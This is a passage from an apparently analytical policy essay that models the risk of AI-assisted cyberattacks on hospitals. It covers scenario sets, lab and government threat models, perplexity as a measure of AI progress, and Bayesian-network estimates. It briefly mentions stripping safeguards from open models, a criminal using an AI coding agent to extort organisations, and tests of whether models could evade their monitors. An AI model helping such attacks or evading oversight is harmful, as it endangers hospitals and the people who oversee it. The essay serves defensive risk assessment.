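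Nine yes-or-no drivers give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team looked at pairs and triplets of drivers and discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. For instance, it dropped the combination of a US-China arms race and no automated AI research, because it thought governments would not treat AI as so urgent without rapid gains. This left five scenarios with two endings each. This method is quicker than cross-impact balance analysis but relies more on the team's judgement.

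A country could not adopt these futures unchanged. CFG counts misuse as large-scale only if it causes more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion in economic damage or a shift of more than 3% in election outcomes. The hospital attack could therefore happen in a future where CFG counts safeguards against misuse as sufficient. CFG also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models cause no large-scale misuse. It considered them plausible but less useful to policymakers, so the share of scenarios that contain misuse is not an estimate of its probability.

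Even a careful team can define a term inconsistently. CFG defines a narrow American lead over China as less than one year, but describes it as at least one year when explaining why it discarded a combination. If a lab copied one definition and a ministry copied the other, they would hold opposite assumptions about the length of a narrow lead.

The main objection to a common set is that AI changes too quickly. For example, "Decentralised mayhem" is one ending of a scenario in which AI progress levels off during 2026. Progress sped up instead, so a country that had adopted the whole scenario in 2025 would now be relying on a false starting assumption. Any mistakes in a common set would also spread to everyone who used it, as happened with the retracted climate damage formula.

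But the wave of attacks requires only a capable open model and somebody who can remove its safeguards, so it doesn't depend on the part that turned out wrong. The people who maintain a common set could therefore share a few events and milestones of this kind, leave the rest of the story to each country, and issue a new version when a milestone passes. This looser link would make results harder to compare, but it would take less work to maintain.

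Existing sets, including those of the UK government and the OECD, fall far short of this. CFG's researchers exchanged drafts and criticism with other organisations through the AI Scenarios Network, an informal study group founded by the research organisation Convergence Analysis. Such a group could agree on common milestones but could not make anyone adopt them.

### A model built from labs' estimates

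A regulator who wants a numerical risk estimate would do better to start with the labs. Some of the necessary methods already exist. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, contains nine models of cyber risk. Each one divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed, and how much harm they do. The models relate these changes to AI systems' scores on standard tests, so an analyst can update the risk estimate when a better system appears.

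The SaferAI researchers combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the result. For the hospitals, it might draw between 6 and 24 attempts a year, each with a 0.1% to 0.4% chance of success. The risk over two years could then be from 1.2% to 17.5%. The government's figure of 4.7% falls within this range but looks much more exact than it is.

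However, labs' estimates may be a poor foundation, because labs have a commercial reason to estimate low and test scores are only weak evidence of what criminals will achieve. Touzet and colleagues say researchers still have to validate the links between lab tests and real-world risk.

Adding up the estimates would also count some attackers many times. If ten labs each assume that the same six gangs will use their model, the regulator's total would include 60 gangs. The total would also leave out any developer that publishes no estimate, even though a gang might prefer that developer's model because it has the weakest safeguards.

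The regulator can avoid the double counting by taking the number of attempts from intelligence officials and asking the labs only for the effects of each model and its safeguards. Low estimates would still be a problem, but an outside evaluator could check those effects more easily than a lab's forecast of deaths. No regulator appears to have published a combined estimate.

### A crosswalk between existing threat models

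An analyst could start a crosswalk immediately because, unlike both of those designs, it doesn't require labs and governments to change how they work. It would show, for example, that the lab's minimum is 2,000 deaths and the government's is 200, and how to convert a six-month risk into a two-year one.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) does part of this work for labs. It compares eight companies' cyber thresholds and sorts them by shared elements, such as the attacker's skill and whether AI can carry out a whole attack by itself. The comparison does not cover national or global threat models.

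A crosswalk can also become outdated quickly. The January comparison includes a cyber capability from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but the current version has no separate cyber threshold. Every entry would need a date and someone responsible for checking it.

More basically, nobody can convert a term that has no definition. Jackson and colleagues criticise words such as "meaningful" and "significant", which many companies use to describe how much help a model gives. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework suggested that a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks. An analyst could turn that figure into extra attacks per year. OpenAI later removed it, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

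A crosswalk is still useful when some of its cells are empty, because each gap gives an official a specific question to ask. If a lab's threshold refers to "meaningful" help, the official can ask how many more attempts would succeed with that help. If the lab refuses to answer, the official at least knows not to treat its statement as reassurance.

### Which drivers could everyone share?

All three designs work better if everyone uses the same measure of AI progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

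A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If q₁ to q_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then:

log-perplexity = −(log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log q_N) ÷ N

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. If that probability rose to one in two, its perplexity would fall to 2, so lower perplexity is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the "loss". They measure it after pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and before reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant.

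Under the proposal, labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and no lab would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. OpenAI published its models' losses, although this helps competitors. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes that discussion of the measure will contribute to the safety standards that labs agreed to establish under the White House Accords.

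Perplexity has an advantage over computing power, which laws and scenarios often use to identify advanced models. Labs keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, and perplexity reflects at least some of those gains. CFG defines a powerful open-weight model as one trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. But *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10²⁶. An open-weight model of the same quality could therefore fall short of CFG's threshold by a factor of ten.

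Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's own models. Faisal gives their losses alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures finished models:

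| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but reinforcement learning made o1 and o3 far more capable. A rule that prohibited any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Labs could respond by building smaller pretrained models and relying more on reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

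The figures are also hard to compare between companies. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that OpenAI measured its losses on its own internal source code. Anthropic used different data and units. An outside evaluator could solve part of this by testing every model on the same hidden text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, since companies split text into tokens differently.

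Loss still has some use despite these objections. Kaplan supports sharing it and thinks it tends to give a lower bound on capability. If a lab's loss falls sharply, planners have reason to expect more capable models, but capability may also rise while loss stays flat. Mowshowitz values the trend within one company's models more than comparisons between companies.

According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace the single limit with three checks: how capable a finished model is, whether it could evade the systems that monitor it, and how far AI is speeding up the lab's research. A separate proposal from Anthropic, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations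 access to its internal data. Anthropic's redactions to METR's study suggest that these evaluators may not be able to publish much of what they see.

A hospital manager can't use any of these measures to work out how much help a gang can get. For this example, a better shared driver is the month in which a freely available model without safeguards matches the lab's new model on an agreed test of hacking ability. Outsiders can download an open model and test it themselves, so they would need the lab's cooperation only to get the new model's score.

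### A crosswalk for the hospitals

An analyst can now put the three versions of the attack into a common form:

| | Lab | Government | Global | Common form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | At least 2,000 deaths | About 200 deaths | Disruption in many countries | A third of hospitals disabled for a week |
| Attacker | Customer with little skill | Criminal gang | Gangs and lone attackers | Skill, and whether the attacker faces safeguards |
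| Date | January to June 2027 | 2027 and 2028 | From December 2027 | A separate figure for each year |
| Baseline | Risk added to that from existing tools | Total risk with the tools of 2026 | A world in which safeguards have failed | Total risk with and without the new model |

Arithmetic can remove the differences in date and harm. The government's period is four times as long as the lab's. Suppose also that one in ten attacks on this scale would kill 2,000 people, perhaps because it coincided with an epidemic. The lab's figure then becomes:

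0.002 × 4 × 10 = 0.08 percentage points

That is 1 in 1,250 instead of 1 in 50,000, although nobody has changed their mind about the model.

The attacker is harder to convert, and the lab would have to repeat its tests with people as skilled as the gang's members.

After these conversions, one contradiction remains. The government assumes that gangs' tools will not improve before the end of 2028, but in the global version they improve greatly in December 2027. The lab's version ends in June, so it is compatible with both, but it also does not cover the lab's plan to publish its weights.

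### From the lab's tests to a national probability

The government based its estimate on six gangs that each make two attempts a year, or 24 attempts over two years. To succeed, a gang has to enter one hospital's network, reach systems that many hospitals share, and keep them out of action for a week. The assessors put the chances of these steps at 20%, 10% and 10%, each assuming the previous steps succeeded. Each attempt therefore has a 0.2% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in 24 attempts is 1 − 0.998²⁴, or 4.7%.

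The lab can use a Bayesian network, the method Jackson and colleagues recommend, to estimate how its model changes these figures. The network is a diagram of connected variables in which the probability of each one depends on those that lead to it. Its main strength is that it can combine test results, records of past attacks and expert opinion, and analysts can update it as evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues apply the method to phishing, in which attackers send fraudulent messages to trick people into giving them access.

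In a very small network for the hospitals, the model makes messages more convincing, and convincing messages make entry more likely:

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Message is convincing | 40% | 80% |
| Gang gets in if it is convincing | 35% | 35% |
| Gang gets in if it is not | 10% | 10% |
| Overall chance of entry | 20% | 30% |

The last row is a weighted average. With the model, it is 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 10% = 30%. If the two later stages stay the same, an attempt with the model's help succeeds 0.3% of the time.

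Analysts can also use the network to infer causes from outcomes. If a gang using the model breaks in, the chance that its message was convincing is 28 ÷ 30, or 93%, compared with 70% for a gang without it. Investigators who kept finding convincing messages after break-ins would have some evidence that gangs were using such models, and could adjust the other estimates.

Suppose the lab's safeguards block the model's help in 80% of attempts. The average chance of success is then 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 0.3% = 0.22%, and the national risk over two years rises from 4.7% to 5.1%. This increase of nearly half a percentage point is almost six times the converted figure for beginners. It would move the attack into the 5–25% band on a register like the UK's. Officials should not read much into the change of band, because the uncertainty in the estimate is far larger than the increase.

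A real network would have many more variables and would still simplify heavily. Jackson and colleagues warn that networks often treat each stage as a complete success or failure, that data on AI-assisted attacks is scarce, and that industry reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand. The assumed two attempts per gang per year may also soon be far too low. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in one month.

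The government can also check its national figure against a global one. Suppose 30 similar countries each expect 12 attempts a year, or 360 in total. International police know of 20 capable gangs that can each make eight attempts a year, or 160 in total. The national estimates fail the upward test, probably because several countries have counted the same gangs. Scaling every country's estimate down in proportion would reduce this country's risk from 5.1% to 2.3%. That would be a mistake if gangs prefer this country because its hospitals pay ransoms, or if the police have missed some gangs. The government can keep its figure for now, but it should ask the other 29 countries which gangs they counted.

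### A global assumption applied to one country

Information also has to pass from higher levels to lower ones. Suppose the government accepts the assumption that an equally capable model without safeguards becomes available at the end of 2027. Every attempt in 2028 then has a 0.3% chance of success. The number of attempts rises too, say from 12 to 40, because existing gangs make more attempts and newcomers join them.

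| Assumption | 2027 | 2028 | Risk over both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools stay as they were in 2026 | 12 attempts at 0.2% | 12 at 0.2% | 4.7% |
| Gangs use the lab's guarded model | 12 at 0.22% | 12 at 0.22% | 5.1% |
| An unguarded model appears at the end of 2027 | 12 at 0.22% | 40 at 0.3% | 13.6% |

The 13.6% applies only if the global assumption comes true. Officials who gave that a one-in-five chance would put the overall risk at 0.8 × 5.1% + 0.2 × 13.6%, or 6.8%.

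If another developer released the unguarded model, the marginal risk of the lab's own model would fall to almost nothing in 2028. The lab could then accurately report lower risk from its model, even though the country's hospitals had become much less safe that year.

### What each level would do differently

The lab can still defend its January release, because its safeguards keep the increase in national risk small. Its plan to publish the weights is harder to defend. If no other developer has released an equally capable model, the lab would itself make the global assumption true. It should delay publication at least until the hospitals have had time to prepare.

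The government can use the combined model to compare defences. If the unguarded model appears, improving the lab's safeguards so that they block 90% of help with attacks instead of 80% would lower the two-year risk only from 13.6% to 13.5%, because most of the danger would come from the unguarded model. Separating the hospitals' shared systems, so that an attack is half as likely to spread, would lower the risk to 7.1%. The government should therefore spend the money on separating the systems and aim to finish by December 2027 instead of the end of 2028.

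The global decision that changes is how to limit the release of open models. In CFG's story, governments ban the publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only after the attacks. Such a ban would not cover an open-weight model as efficient as most of the Claude models from 2026. Negotiators would do better to base the limit on tested hacking ability and agree on it before a model reaches that level.

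People could still disagree about the one-in-five chance of an unguarded model and the number of new attackers it would attract, because both are guesses. The 30 countries still have to work out which gangs they have counted twice. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of open models. In CFG's story, governments are reluctant to restrict them because public services use them to protect sensitive data, and hospitals could be among the users who lose most from a delay.
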